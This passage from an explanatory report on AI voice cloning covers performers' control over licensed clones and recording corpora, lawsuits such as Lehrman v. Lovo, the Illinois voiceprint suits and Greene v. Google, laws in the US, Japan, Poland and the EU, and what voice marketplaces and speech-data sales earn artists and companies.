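The tools that could help her belong to other companies. Biometric Update reports that ElevenLabs has a "No-Go" list that blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures, but a busy audiobook narrator probably isn't on it. Extending such lists to everyone who asks would be fairer, but each service would then need a voiceprint of each person. Even an actor who distrusts cloning companies would have to give one to all of them to keep them from copying her voice. The block might also prevent a colleague who sounds like her from selling a clone of his own voice.

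Blocks don't help with models that people can download and run at home, because users can remove the blocks. As imitation improves and needs less audio, an actor gains less from keeping her good studio recordings secret. Her remaining option is to take legal action against the imitator or the company whose tool he used. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* describes a petition asking the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, to hold cloning companies accountable.

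Licensing her voice may still help an artist a little. It gives honest customers a place to buy the voice, and a complete list of authorised uses lets her quickly show a website that a suspicious advertisement is unauthorised. Neither deters a fraudster who wants to impersonate her in a call to her grandmother.

### What she can take back

When the actor withdraws her hosted clone, the company can refuse new customers the same day. It can also cut off existing customers that day, unless it has promised them a notice period.

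On ElevenLabs' marketplace, withdrawing a voice and deleting it are separate steps. The company's *How do I delete a voice I've shared with the Voice Library?* tells owners to stop sharing first. Deletion is permanent, but an owner who agreed to a notice period has to wait for it to expire before deleting the voice. Until then, the clone stays on the company's servers, where a leak or a dishonest employee could expose it.

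ElevenLabs and ACE Studio, another company with a voice library, also let customers keep whatever they generate during the notice period, which ACE Studio sets at 180 days. A customer who hears that a voice is leaving can use that time to stockpile recordings. A contract could prevent this by capping the amount of new audio, or by allowing customers to finish existing projects but not start others.

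Some of these problems also exist with traditional recordings. An actor who records in person can't make viewers forget an advertisement or take back audiobooks that people have already downloaded. But she can sell the right to broadcast a recording for a limited time, after which the advertiser must pay again or take it off the air. A voice licence can set the same kind of limit on generated audio. This would give her a claim against a company that keeps running an advertisement after the licence expires, but not against strangers who have copied it.

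An actor who withdraws her voice in protest may also find that the customer replaces it with a similar one. When Articulate told users they would lose some ElevenLabs voices, it recommended replacements. Its software would automatically switch to a similar voice when users regenerated a course for a new translation.

An artist can withdraw much less when her recordings are part of a corpus. The seller can leave them out of future deliveries, and a contract can require laboratories to delete their copies and exclude her from the next model they train. The existing model still works. Unless the contract says otherwise, so does any model that another developer has trained on its synthetic speech, as Alania-2 was trained on a larger system's output.

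### Two products with different kinds of control

Moody Pines sells, or plans to sell, voice clones and corpora of recordings. If it hosts the clones and asks the artist before each job, its promise of control has a solid technical basis, because it could switch the service off. The promise has no such basis for a corpus, because the laboratory holds the files and Moody Pines can't take them back. The finished model might not sound like any of the people who made the recordings, and the Ethovox agreement requires that it not sound like them.

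This protects performers from impersonation, but it also makes broken promises harder to notice. If a carmaker uses a clone outside its licence, the actor or one of her friends may hear it on the radio. If a laboratory licensed a corpus for audiobook research and then used it to build a telesales system, nobody could tell by listening, and the actor would have to rely on the laboratory's records.

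Moody Pines could fairly argue that artists can have control without being able to switch a model off. Its contracts could limit each corpus to one model or one purpose, and forbid the laboratory to resell the recordings, imitate the contributors or use the model's output to train another system. An auditor could compare the laboratory's training records with the licence. Contributors could earn a share for as long as the model is in use. SAG-AFTRA's agreement with Ethovox already has a similar purpose limit, and both the union and individual performers can take disputes to arbitration. A company that supplies new recordings every year also has some commercial leverage, because it could withhold the next batch from a laboratory that breaks the contract.

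These rights are worthwhile, and for many actors regular payment and a say over what the voice is used for may matter more than the power to withdraw. Unlike an off switch, however, they help after someone discovers a breach, and they depend on the quality of the audit and the money available for a dispute. A small startup may hesitate to take action against a laboratory that provides most of its income. The company should therefore ask about the clone and the corpus separately, so that an actor can agree to the clone and refuse the corpus.

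Moody Pines has disclosed little that would let an artist judge whether she would keep control of her cloned voice. It told XYZ that artists set the terms for their voices, but it hasn't said publicly whether clones stay on its own servers, whether artists can see the usage logs or whether it watermarks its audio. It also hasn't published its rules for withdrawal or the limits it places on laboratories that buy a corpus. Its tools were still in pre-deployment in June 2026, so it may not have settled all of these points.

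In its answers to NAVA, the company promised performers "full control." That slightly exaggerates their control over a hosted clone, because nobody can recall its published audio, and seriously exaggerates their control over a corpus. Podsiadło was more careful when she described the licensing of training material to XYZ. She said it gives creators "greater control" over their voices than they would otherwise have, and a well-written contract could provide that for both products.

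## Does the law give people control over their voices?

No single law gives an actor a right over her voice that she can enforce against people she has never dealt with, such as a stranger who uses it in an advertisement. Several laws each protect something different, and which one she relies on can decide the case.

Copyright protects a recording. If someone copies four hours of a performer's studio audio, the copyright owner can sue, though the owner may be the company that paid for the session. American copyright law expressly allows new recordings that imitate the sounds in an old one, so a clone that reads a new script in the performer's voice doesn't usually infringe copyright, however close the likeness.

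The right of publicity covers the commercial use of a person's identity, which in some places includes the voice. The classic American case is *Midler v. Ford* (1988). Ford's advertising agency had permission to use a song that Bette Midler had recorded, and it hired another singer to sound like her. A federal appeals court held that Midler could sue, even though nobody had copied her record. But the court limited its ruling to cases where someone deliberately imitates a widely known professional singer's voice to sell a product, so a working narrator can't rely on it.

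Biometric privacy law applies to voiceprints. A company can violate it even if no listener ever hears a voice like the actor's, so the law might cover a base model that doesn't sound like anyone in particular. Contracts are the most flexible protection because the parties can write almost any limit into them, but they don't bind a stranger who clones the actor's voice from a podcast.

### How Lovo got two actors' voices

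*Lehrman v. Lovo*, a New York case, has tested most of these laws at once. *Opinion and Order* (J. Paul Oetken, 2025) recounts the facts as the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage allege them, because a judge deciding whether a case can go ahead has to assume that such allegations are true.

In October 2019, a user called "tomlsg" contacted Sage on Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work, and asked her to record test scripts for radio advertisements. When she asked how the recordings would be used, the user replied that they would stay inside the company and "will not require rights of any sort". She delivered the recordings and received $400. In May 2020, another anonymous user hired Lehrman for $1,200 and promised to use his recordings only for internal, academic research. Lehrman asked for a guarantee that the scripts would not be used for anything else, and the user gave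 it.

Both buyers worked for Lovo, a Californian startup that sells text-to-speech subscriptions. According to the actors, "tomlsg" was its co-founder Tom Lee. They found out in July 2023, when they heard a synthetic narrator who sounded just like Lehrman on an episode of the podcast *Deadline Strike Talk*. Lovo was offering his voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". In 2020 it had also played part of Sage's real recording next to her clone in a pitch to investors.

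When the actors' lawyers wrote to Lovo, it acknowledged making both characters from the Fiverr recordings. It said it had permission, that hardly anyone used the voices and that it had removed them. The actors dispute this and say both voices remained available. They sued in May 2024, on behalf of themselves and everyone else whose voice Lovo had used without permission.

### What Oetken allowed to go ahead

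Lovo asked Oetken to dismiss the whole case. In July 2025 he dismissed part of it.

| Claim | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Goes ahead | The messages set out the work, the price and the limits on use |
| New York right of publicity | Goes ahead | The law can cover a clone of a living person's voice |
| New York consumer protection | Goes ahead | The actors adequately alleged deceptive conduct |
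| Copyright in Sage's recording, used in the pitch | Goes ahead | Lovo played the actual recording |
| Copyright, for training on the recordings | Dismissed, but the actors may try again | They didn't explain what training involves |
| Copyright, for speech generated by the clones | Dismissed | Imitating a recording isn't copying it |
| Federal trademark law | Dismissed | The voices didn't work as trademarks |

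The contract ruling is good news for freelancers, because an actor who asks what a recording is for and keeps the answer may already have a usable contract. Lovo argued that an agreement lasting this long needed a signed document, and that the chat messages didn't identify the company. Oetken answered that a screen name can serve as a signature if the person using it means to be bound. Fiverr's standard terms also helped the actors. They gave buyers all rights in the work they paid for, but excluded commercials unless a voiceover buyer paid extra, which Lovo hadn't done.

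New York's publicity law forbids using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that the law must exclude digital replicas of living people, because the state had added a rule on replicas of dead performers in 2021. Oetken disagreed, because New York's highest court had already accepted in 2018 that a computer-generated figure could count as a portrait of a living person, so legislators had no need to repeat the point.

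Lovo's argument that the actors had sued too late came closer to succeeding. Actors have one year to sue under this law, counted from the first publication, and Lovo had been marketing the two voices for longer than that. But a clone keeps producing new sentences, and Oetken thought each new use might count as a new publication. He left the question open until both sides had gathered evidence. If other judges treat each use as a new publication, a company that keeps selling a disputed clone will find it hard to argue that the deadline has passed.

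More broadly, Oetken refused trademark protection because it would let performers sue people who happen to sound like them. Owners can also sell trademark rights permanently, and he cited a case in which the Cousteau Society, which held the explorer Jacques Cousteau's rights, used them against his granddaughter to stop her using his name and likeness in her business. Performers who want the law to treat a voice as property could face a similar risk, because someone else could end up owning the rights to their voice.

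It is still unclear whether training a voice model on someone's recordings infringes copyright, the question that matters most to a company with a base model. Oetken dismissed the claim about training because the actors had said only that Lovo "used" their recordings to train its software, without explaining how, though he thought they could easily add that. Lovo had also raised fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission, but only in a single sentence. Oetken did not decide whether it applied, but he cited a June 2025 ruling in which another federal judge found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use. That ruling doesn't settle whether a company can claim fair use for speech it obtained under a false description, and Lovo's finances may now keep this court from deciding.

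### A good claim against a company with little money

Oetken was due to hear another motion to dismiss on 16 June 2026. Before then, Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells what a company owns and divides the proceeds among its creditors. Oetken paused the case on 28 May and cancelled all conferences and deadlines "pending further order", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Berkeley-based AI company Lovo files for bankruptcy* (2026).

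Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. The liabilities estimate can't include much for what the actors might win. Subtracting it from the assets leaves about $227,000. That might compensate two actors reasonably well, but Lehrman and Sage sued on behalf of a class, and Lovo advertised that it had built its software from thousands of voices. If 1,000 people shared the money, each would get about $227, before deducting the trustee's costs and the lawyers' fees.

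The actors had unusually good evidence in the messages and Lovo's admission of where the clones came from. After two years they had won a favourable ruling but no damages. Moody Pines is also a young company, and an actor's right to sue it may be worth no more than the money it has left when something goes wrong. Insurance, or royalties held in a separate account, would protect her better than a more strongly worded promise.

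Bankruptcy can also transfer a voice clone to a new owner. If Lovo's voice models have any value, the trustee may try to sell them. New York's publicity law would still apply to a buyer who used the voices commercially without written consent, but Lehrman and Sage would have to find that buyer and sue again.

### Nine lawsuits over voiceprints

In May 2026, seven Illinois residents filed nine proposed class actions against Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung, Adobe and ElevenLabs. The plaintiffs include the broadcast journalists Carol Marin and Philip Rogers, three investigative podcasters and two audiobook narrators. Their Chicago law firm, Loevy & Loevy, said they want damages and restitution for "widespread violations" of the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA).

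Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, protects voiceprints, along with fingerprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. Before a company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep the data, and the person must sign a release. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. People can sue without showing that they lost money. A court can award $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since 2024, the law has limited each person to one award when a company repeatedly collects the same data in the same way. For a class of 10,000 people, the total would be between $10 million and $50 million.

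All nine suits depend on the claim that developers took voiceprints from public recordings. Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) alleges that Meta fed hundreds of thousands of hours of speech into models such as Voicebox and SeamlessM4T and extracted the speakers' voiceprints. The firm's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026) accuses ElevenLabs of building an $11 billion business on the voices of journalists, narrators and actors. The suit against Google covers Gemini Live, YouTube's automatic dubbing and Google Assistant, among other products, according to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*. Baird Holm's *Evolving AI Claims* (2026) notes that the Google suit also relies on other Illinois laws, including the Right of Publicity Act. None of these allegations has been tried yet.

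The plaintiffs argue that Google could have complied. Loevy & Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026) points to the company's own voice-cloning products, Custom Voice and Chirp 3 Instant Custom Voice. The complaint also lists what Google has paid to settle earlier privacy claims: about $100 million over face grouping in Google Photos, $8.75 million over the voices and faces of Illinois schoolchildren, and $1.375 billion to the state of Texas. A settlement isn't an admission, however, and the people in those cases used Google's products or appeared in its users' photographs, which is a more direct connection with the company than that of a narrator whose audiobook a developer found online.

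### What Google and Meta answer

MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) confirms that Google and Meta asked for dismissal in late July 2026. Shopifreaks' *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors' AI training suits* (2026) gives the fullest account of their arguments. Google said it trains on licensed YouTube content and that the plaintiffs allege no facts showing that it extracts voiceprints or produces a voice the public would recognise as theirs. Meta said nothing supports the claim that it used the plaintiffs' recordings. Neither judge appears to have ruled by early December.

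The argument about missing evidence is serious. The plaintiffs pleaded "on information and belief", meaning they expect to prove their claims but don't yet have the proof. According to Kaamel's *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*, Google complains that they don't identify which recordings entered its training data, but only Google could tell them. If judges require plaintiffs to name particular files before a case can start, developers benefit from keeping their training data secret. In the Lovo case, Oetken suggested that plaintiffs without access to a company's software could rely on general knowledge of how such software works, but his ruling concerned copyright and doesn't bind the judges in Illinois.

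Google's reliance on licensed YouTube content looks weaker against claims under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) than against copyright claims. A licence from the recording's owner can be a defence to a copyright claim, but BIPA requires a release from the person whose voiceprint the company takes, who may not be the uploader.

The hardest question is whether training a speech model involves taking a voiceprint. A recording isn't a voiceprint, but many text-to-speech systems turn recordings into speaker embeddings, sets of numbers that software can compare to tell whether two clips come from the same person. A developer can argue that it uses the embeddings to generate speech and never to identify anyone.

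A federal court in California gave that reply little weight. In late June, the judge refused to dismiss *Delgado v. Meta*, in which users of the Messenger app accuse Meta of collecting their voiceprints, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In 'Voiceprint' Battle* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* concludes from the ruling that companies face a real risk if they process voice data in ways that could identify people, even if they never use it for that. The ruling lets the case proceed but doesn't decide it. Even if the Illinois judges take the same view, the plaintiffs there will still have to show that Google and Meta created data that could identify people from the plaintiffs' own recordings.

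### David Greene and the voice called Charlie

A plaintiff can avoid much of this difficulty by suing over what a model produces. David Greene, a former host at the American public radio network NPR, sued Google on this basis in January 2026. Google's NotebookLM turns documents into a podcast with two AI presenters, and Greene alleges that the default male voice, which he calls "Charlie", has his sound, cadence and mannerisms. He argues that Google deliberately made the voice resemble his, by whatever technical means. He relies on California's publicity statute, its older judge-made right of publicity, its unfair competition law and a claim of unjust enrichment.

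Google denies that NotebookLM cloned David Greene's voice. Its spokesperson José Castañeda said the tool's voice comes from a paid professional actor, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*. Greene cites a forensic analysis that gave 53–60% confidence that his recordings had helped to train the voice. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the same software gives similar scores to presenters unconnected to NotebookLM.

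Google first tried to turn the dispute into a copyright case. Federal copyright law overrides state claims that cover the same ground, so Greene could have lost his publicity claims. Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the attempt in July and sent the case back to state court (*Order Granting Motion to Remand*, 2026). Breyer reasoned that Greene's claims concern the sound of NotebookLM's voice, and that copyright doesn't cover a voice because no recording can capture the whole of it. Google argued that *Midler* was different because a human singer had done the imitating, but Breyer replied that the ruling concerned imitation in general.

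In October the state judge also ruled against Google, overruling its demurrer (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). A demurrer is a request to end a lawsuit because the facts alleged wouldn't justify a remedy even if they were true. Greene can now try to prove his case, but the ruling doesn't mean that Google copied him.

Musicians are suing the AI music company Suno in Massachusetts, alleging that users can type in an artist's name and get songs that evoke that artist. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) reports that a federal judge let this publicity case, too, continue in November. The typed name helps to show whom the user wanted to imitate. NotebookLM's listeners never typed Greene's name, so he has to rely on the resemblance and on what he can learn about how Google chose the voice.

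If Google's account is right, the Greene case also raises a problem for licensed voices. Two people can sound alike, and the actor behind Charlie is as entitled to earn a living from his own voice as Greene is. Moody Pines could record a performer with full consent and still face a complaint from a better-known broadcaster who sounds similar. Its best defence would be the performer's contract and the original recordings, which would show where the voice came from. They would help less if the company had asked the performer to imitate somebody.

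### A right without an order in Tokyo

A Japanese court reached a similar conclusion about imitation on 30 September 2026. Kenjiro Tsuda, an anime actor known for his deep voice, had objected to a TikTok account that used an AI voice like his to narrate videos about urban legends. *Lawsuit Filed in Japan against AI-Generated Voice Use* reports that the account posted at least 188 of these videos between July 2024 and September 2025. The defence argued that the voice only sounded like Tsuda's and that the videos hadn't harmed his reputation.

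Yamaguchi (2026), in *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*, reports that Presiding Judge Aya Takahashi said a voice, like a portrait, symbolises an individual's personality. She held that using the voice with an obvious intention of exploiting its commercial appeal infringed Tsuda's publicity rights. No Japanese court had previously recognised such a right in a voice.

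The court nevertheless dismissed Tsuda's demand that the videos be deleted, because the account had already closed. That narrow reason shouldn't stop the next actor from getting videos removed while they are still online. The emphasis on commercial appeal may be a greater obstacle. Viewers often remarked on the resemblance to Tsuda, who has starred in popular series. Few people could name the narrator of a training course, so she would find it much harder to show that someone had traded on her fame.

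### American statutes, and a bill

Publicity rights in the United States come from the states, so the same voice clone can be lawful in one state and unlawful in another. In its report on digital replicas, the US Copyright Office concluded that "new federal legislation is urgently needed" (quoted in HHR Art Law, *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, 2025).

The main proposal is the NO FAKES Act, which members of both houses of Congress reintroduced in April 2025. It would give everyone, famous or not, a federal right to authorise realistic digital replicas of their voice or appearance. During a person's lifetime, a licence could last no more than ten years and would have to describe the intended uses. Online platforms would have to take down unauthorised replicas after a valid complaint. For Lehrman and Sage, such a law would have settled whether a clone of a living person's voice is covered, but it would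 not have made Lovo any more able to pay them. The right would apply only to replicas that people can readily identify as a particular person, so it would not cover a base model that sounds like no one in particular.

Tennessee has gone further than most states. Its ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's actual voice and any simulation that people can readily identify as that person's. It can also make someone liable for offering a tool whose main purpose is to produce people's voices without their permission. That rule would probably not cover a general speech model with many legitimate uses, but it might cover a website that offers clones of named singers.

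California's publicity statute sets minimum damages of $750 and lets a successful plaintiff claim the profits too. The statute mentions voices, but in *Midler* the appeals court read this to cover a person's actual voice, not an imitation of it. Midler won under the judge-made right instead, which helps explain why Greene pleads both. Whether an AI voice trained on a person's recordings counts as the actual voice or as an imitation is a new question.

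Moody Pines operates in Los Angeles and New York, so the laws that should concern it most are California's and New York's limits on replica contracts. Since January 2025, both states have made a replica clause unenforceable if it meets three conditions: it lets a company use a replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person, it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and the performer had no lawyer or union to negotiate it. A clause that allows "any use in any medium" could be unenforceable if an actor signed it alone at the end of a recording session. These laws protect performers without a union contract, including many voice actors, but they don't set a price or stop anyone from signing a bad deal that describes its uses clearly.

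### Warsaw and the rules of the European Union

Moody Pines would face different rules at its planned hub in Warsaw. Poland's Civil Code protects personal rights and gives an open list of examples, such as a person's name, image and honour. The list doesn't mention the voice, but Polish lawyers generally accept that it belongs there. An actor, famous or not, can ask a court to order an infringer to stop and to undo the effects of the infringement, and the court can award her money. Personal rights stay with the person, so an actor in Warsaw can permit a company to use her voice but can't sell the right itself. The Cousteau problem that worried Oetken shouldn't arise in the same form.

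The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats a recording of an identifiable speaker as personal data, and anyone who uses it needs a lawful reason. One such reason is the speaker's consent, which she can withdraw at any time, though this doesn't make earlier use unlawful. A company can also rely on a contract with the performer, or on its own legitimate interests unless the performer's interests outweigh them. If Moody Pines relies on an actor's consent, she can withdraw it whatever the licence says about notice, but if it relies on the contract, she will mostly have to leave on the contract's terms.

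The GDPR's stricter rules for biometric data apply only when someone processes the data to identify a person uniquely. They clearly cover software that verifies callers by their voices, but may not cover a speech model that uses the same kind of numbers to read an audiobook. Developers in Europe therefore have a better answer to the voiceprint argument than Meta had in *Delgado*, although the ordinary rules on personal data still apply to them.

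European copyright law also lets companies copy material for text and data mining, or automated analysis, if they have lawful access to it and the rights holder hasn't opted out in a suitable way. For material online, opting out generally requires a notice that software can read. A narrator whose publisher never added one may have little say over copying for training, even if she holds rights in her performance.

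The EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate synthetic audio to mark it so that software can detect it, as far as technically feasible. That condition allows for the weaknesses Juvela found in watermarks. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with a lighter duty for evidently artistic or satirical work. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date, although the EU institutions have since moved to give systems already on the market more time to add the marks. An unauthorised clone with a correct label would satisfy the Act, because the label only has to show that the voice is artificial, not whether the person whose voice was cloned agreed.

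### What a buyer gets with licensed recordings

An AI laboratory that buys a corpus from Moody Pines would be paying partly for protection against lawsuits, and the value of that protection depends on what the performers signed. BIPA requires a release for the company that obtains a voiceprint, so a release that names only Moody Pines might not cover a laboratory that calculates speaker embeddings from the recordings. The safest release would identify the buyer by name, or at least by type, and cover the extraction of embeddings during training. Illinois also forbids companies to sell or otherwise profit from a person's voiceprint, even with that person's consent. A supplier that includes embeddings with its recordings should take legal advice before dealing with anyone in the state.

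The fines alone don't make scraping more expensive than licensing. If a laboratory scraped 3,000 hours of speech from 750 Americans, about 30 of them might have a claim, because just under 4% of Americans live in Illinois. Those claims would be worth between $30,000 and $150,000 in total if each person received a single award. Recording the same amount of speech with paid actors would cost around $3.3 million in session fees at the Ethovox rates. With 100,000 speakers, the awards could reach $4 million to $20 million, which a company the size of Google could easily pay but a startup probably couldn't. Copyright and publicity claims would add to the total, but nobody can estimate them reliably until courts decide whether training on speech is fair use and whether it involves taking a voiceprint.

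Companies that scrape recordings also have a perverse advantage in court. Google and Meta can argue that no plaintiff has shown whose recordings they used, while a laboratory with a licensed corpus has a list of every speaker in it. That list protects the laboratory if it keeps to the licence, but if it uses the corpus for a purpose the licence doesn't allow, each contributor can prove that her voice was included.

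A company that only wants a clone for its advertisements has a simpler decision, because the law is clearest about recognisable voices. New York bans anyone from using a person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent, and this could include the customer as well as the supplier. Lovo told paying subscribers that they had full commercial rights to whatever they generated, but Oetken found that Lehrman and Sage had plausibly alleged that Lovo had no such rights to give. Because Lovo is in bankruptcy, an actor seeking compensation has more reason to consider suing its customers.

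A buyer would usually ask the supplier for an indemnity, a promise to pay if somebody sues. A pre-seed company may have too little money to keep that promise. Reed Smith advises businesses that develop or use AI to look into media liability, cyber and general liability insurance. A careful buyer would also ask to see the actor's signed consent and check that it covers the planned advertisement. Moody Pines should be able to produce that document for every voice in its catalogue. The buyer would need the same evidence for the base model from whoever trained it.

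## Does licensing pay the artists and the company?

An actor earns nothing from her voice clone until somebody pays to use it, however good her licence is. Moody Pines promises performers residuals and licence fees, but it hasn't published its rates or reported any payments. The best evidence on what a clone earns therefore comes from ElevenLabs, the market leader.

### What 10,400 voice owners share

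ElevenLabs began paying people for the use of their voice clones in February 2024. It announced the first million dollars in *We crossed $1M in Voice Library Payouts*, a post that Plushcap, an aggregator of company blogs, dates to October 2024. According to ElevenLabs, the total reached $11 million in November 2025 and more than $22 million six months later. Payouts rose from an average of roughly $125,000 a month in 2024 to $1.8 million a month over those six months. The company was still quoting $11 million in late March 2026, in Music Business Worldwide's *Having paid $11M to voice creators to date, ElevenLabs launches Music Marketplace*, so either that figure was out of date or much of the growth came in the spring.

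The average for the 10,400 people who earn money on the platform is easy to work out:

$22,000,000 ÷ 10,400 ≈ $2,115 each since payouts began

$11,000,000 ÷ 10,400 ≈ $1,058 each for the latest six months

The second figure comes to $176 a month if all 10,400 earned throughout the six months. Some probably joined partway through, so a voice available the whole time may have earned somewhat more on average.

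A mean also doesn't show how unevenly the money was divided. If 1% of the owners (104 people) had earned half the money, for example, each of them would have made about $53,000 in six months, and each of the other 10,296 about $534, or $89 a month. ElevenLabs publishes no median, but its guide for voice owners calls the marketplace a "long-tail model" and describes the income as "maybe not enough to quit your job (yet)".

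ElevenLabs' success stories are much more positive. Jessica Anne Bogart, an animation actor, has earned more from the marketplace than from her previous five years of acting combined. Simon Patrick makes a full-time living from his clone, and his daughter Abby's clone has earned enough for her to leave her day job and write novels. ElevenLabs gives no dollar amounts, and five years of acting income can be a modest sum. All three stories could be true even if the typical owner of a voice clone earns less than $100 a month.

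Earnings depend heavily on volume because the rates are low. The guide, written when total payouts stood at $5 million, gives a default rate of three cents per 1,000 characters of text, and up to 20 cents for voices with a quality badge or a rare accent or tone. At the default rate, a ten-minute script of 9,000 characters earns the voice's owner about 27 cents. ElevenLabs usually sends the money once the balance passes $10, which would take about 37 of those scripts. To earn $1,058, a clone would have to read 35 million characters, or roughly 650 hours of speech. The company now sets its default rate according to the notice period, so current rates may differ.

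An actor in Warsaw may also lose part of her earnings to American tax. ElevenLabs withholds 30% of what she earns from customers in the United States, unless she claims a lower rate under a tax treaty.

### The same artist, in person and as a clone

Victoria Lynn Carroll, a voiceover artist with ten years of full-time experience, has sold both kinds of work. Royle (2026), in *A voiceover artist earns nearly $5K a month renting her voice*, reports that Carroll earns over $4,500 a month from two clones. That is about 25 times the ElevenLabs average, although Royle doesn't name the company or companies that pay her. Carroll now spends "zero hours" on the clones, after taking about a day to record each one and a little time to edit.

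At that pace, the clones bring in $54,000 a year. Carroll made more than $251,000 from voiceovers in 2023, according to documents CNBC reviewed (Media Confidential, 2024). Even two very successful clones would therefore replace only about a fifth of her income in a good year. She says work has fallen off over the last few years and that AI has "made up for that loss". The clones seem to have replaced only the work she lost. Royle warns that people without her experience should expect to earn much less.

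In 2024 her jobs on Fiverr started at $30 for 50 words. At ElevenLabs' old default rate, a clone has to read a million characters, or more than 18 hours of audio, to earn the same amount. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the Fiverr price buys her time and a performance made for one client, while a clone can serve thousands of customers without taking up her time. But a clone still needs a very large number of small customers to make up for losing a few ordinary ones.

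According to SAG-AFTRA, the advantages of union voiceover contracts also include guaranteed minimum rates and credits towards health insurance and retirement benefits. A marketplace royalty has no minimum, so an owner whose voice clone goes out of fashion can earn nothing.

The sums look better for someone who isn't giving up other work. The median American actor earns $24.34 an hour, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics figure quoted by the salary site WealthVieu, so $1,058 is about 43 hours' pay. An owner who earned that for two days of recording and uploading did well by comparison. Many of the 10,400 aren't working actors and had no voiceover income to lose. Professionals whose clients might switch to a clone, whether of their own voice or someone else's, have the most at stake.

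### What voice actors report about their income

There is no good independent survey of what voice clones earn their owners, but two surveys give some idea of the market around them. A British voiceover company surveyed its artists for its *State of the Industry Report 2025*. About 65% said their income had fallen, and 36% of all respondents said it had fallen "significantly". Nearly 25% said it had risen, up from 13% the year before. More than 84% relied on voiceover as their primary or a major source of income.

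The company surveyed only its own subscribers and doesn't give the number who answered. It didn't ask respondents to separate AI from other causes, and several blamed an oversaturated market or cheap gig work. The figures are reasonable evidence that many British voice artists are earning less, but only weak evidence of how much AI contributed.

In the United States, NAVA collected 1,379 responses in January and February 2026 for its survey *The State of Voiceover* (2026), recruiting respondents through social media, voiceover groups and its contact list of about 4,000 people. Of the respondents, 21% said they had knowingly lost work to AI voices, according to NAVA's *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs* (2026), whose headline still gives the previous year's figure. Some said clients had told them that a synthetic voice was faster and cheaper. Others said their regular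 work had stopped with little or no notice. An actor who never hears why a client left can't count the job as lost to AI, so the true share may be higher. But people angry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey from an association that campaigns on it.

Few artists expect clones to make up the difference. In the British survey, the share who saw cloning as easy passive income fell from around 10% to 3% in a year, while the share who wanted nothing to do with it rose from 13% to 28%. But 38% would consider it with proper controls, and 60% of the American respondents to an earlier NAVA survey (2025) were open to a synthetic voice created ethically. Moody Pines would probably have little trouble finding performers, but it needs customers who will pay them enough.

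### Selling recordings to laboratories

Moody Pines' first line of business, building corpora of recordings for AI laboratories, could bring in money before its marketplace exists. The company could sell a corpus exclusively to one laboratory for a high price, or sell copies to several laboratories for less each. Either way, a laboratory that owns a permanent copy has no reason to pay again. For regular income, the company would have to license the recordings for a limited term or keep producing new ones.

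Sellers of speech data rarely publish their prices. Datarade's marketplace listing *Nexdata Multilingual Read Speech Data* is an exception, with prices starting at $5,000 per purchase. The collection holds 65,000 hours of people reading aloud, though $5,000 surely buys only a small part of it. The data company Defined.ai sells access through plans, advertised in *Buy AI Speech Datasets Up to 55% Less*, that give customers a steep discount and the company recurring income. Alconost's *Voice & Speech Data* is closer to what Moody Pines might make. It offers 70 hours of emotional Arabic speech in five dialects and nine speaking styles, ready-made and licensed for AI training, but customers have to ask for a quote.

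The cost of recording is easier to estimate. At the Ethovox session rates, 50 performers who each supply four hours of clean audio would cost about $218,000, or nearly $1,090 per finished hour, before health and retirement contributions. The startup Babel Audio pays people $17 an hour to hold recorded conversations with strangers, according to Tech and Business' *Babel Audio Pays Strangers $17 an Hour to Record Conversations*. Moody Pines would need 44 customers at $5,000 each to recover its session fees, or five at a hypothetical price of $50,000. It has to persuade laboratories that professional performances are worth far more than ordinary conversation.

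Some buyers pay for quality. Sacra's *David AI research-grade speech data* describes David AI as competing on the quality and format of its recordings rather than on price or the number of languages. The company sells natural conversations with each speaker cleanly separated, along with dialect labels and details of the recording. These features address specific weaknesses in speech models, such as losing track of who is talking. A corpus of acted emotion could be similarly useful, since the published models are poor at reading neutral text in a sad or angry voice.

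Demand for training data continues, too. Voice AI firms that want to expand in Germany and the rest of Europe need recordings of local speech. Tech.eu's *Deepslate secures €7.7M for its European voice AI platform* (2026) reports that Deepslate plans to spend part of its new funding on expanding its European training data. Deepslate might buy those recordings or make them itself.

The main threat to an outside supplier is that speech companies can use their own data instead. The research firm Sacra argues in *Vertical Integration Shrinks Speech Data Market* that these companies increasingly improve their models with audio from their own customers' calls. It expects outside suppliers to do best with unusual languages, tightly controlled recordings and private datasets that meet legal requirements. Two of these niches suit Moody Pines fairly well, and customer service calls contain very little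 acting. But a niche supplier can run out of buyers quickly, because a limited number of laboratories train large speech models.

### A small round in a year of large ones

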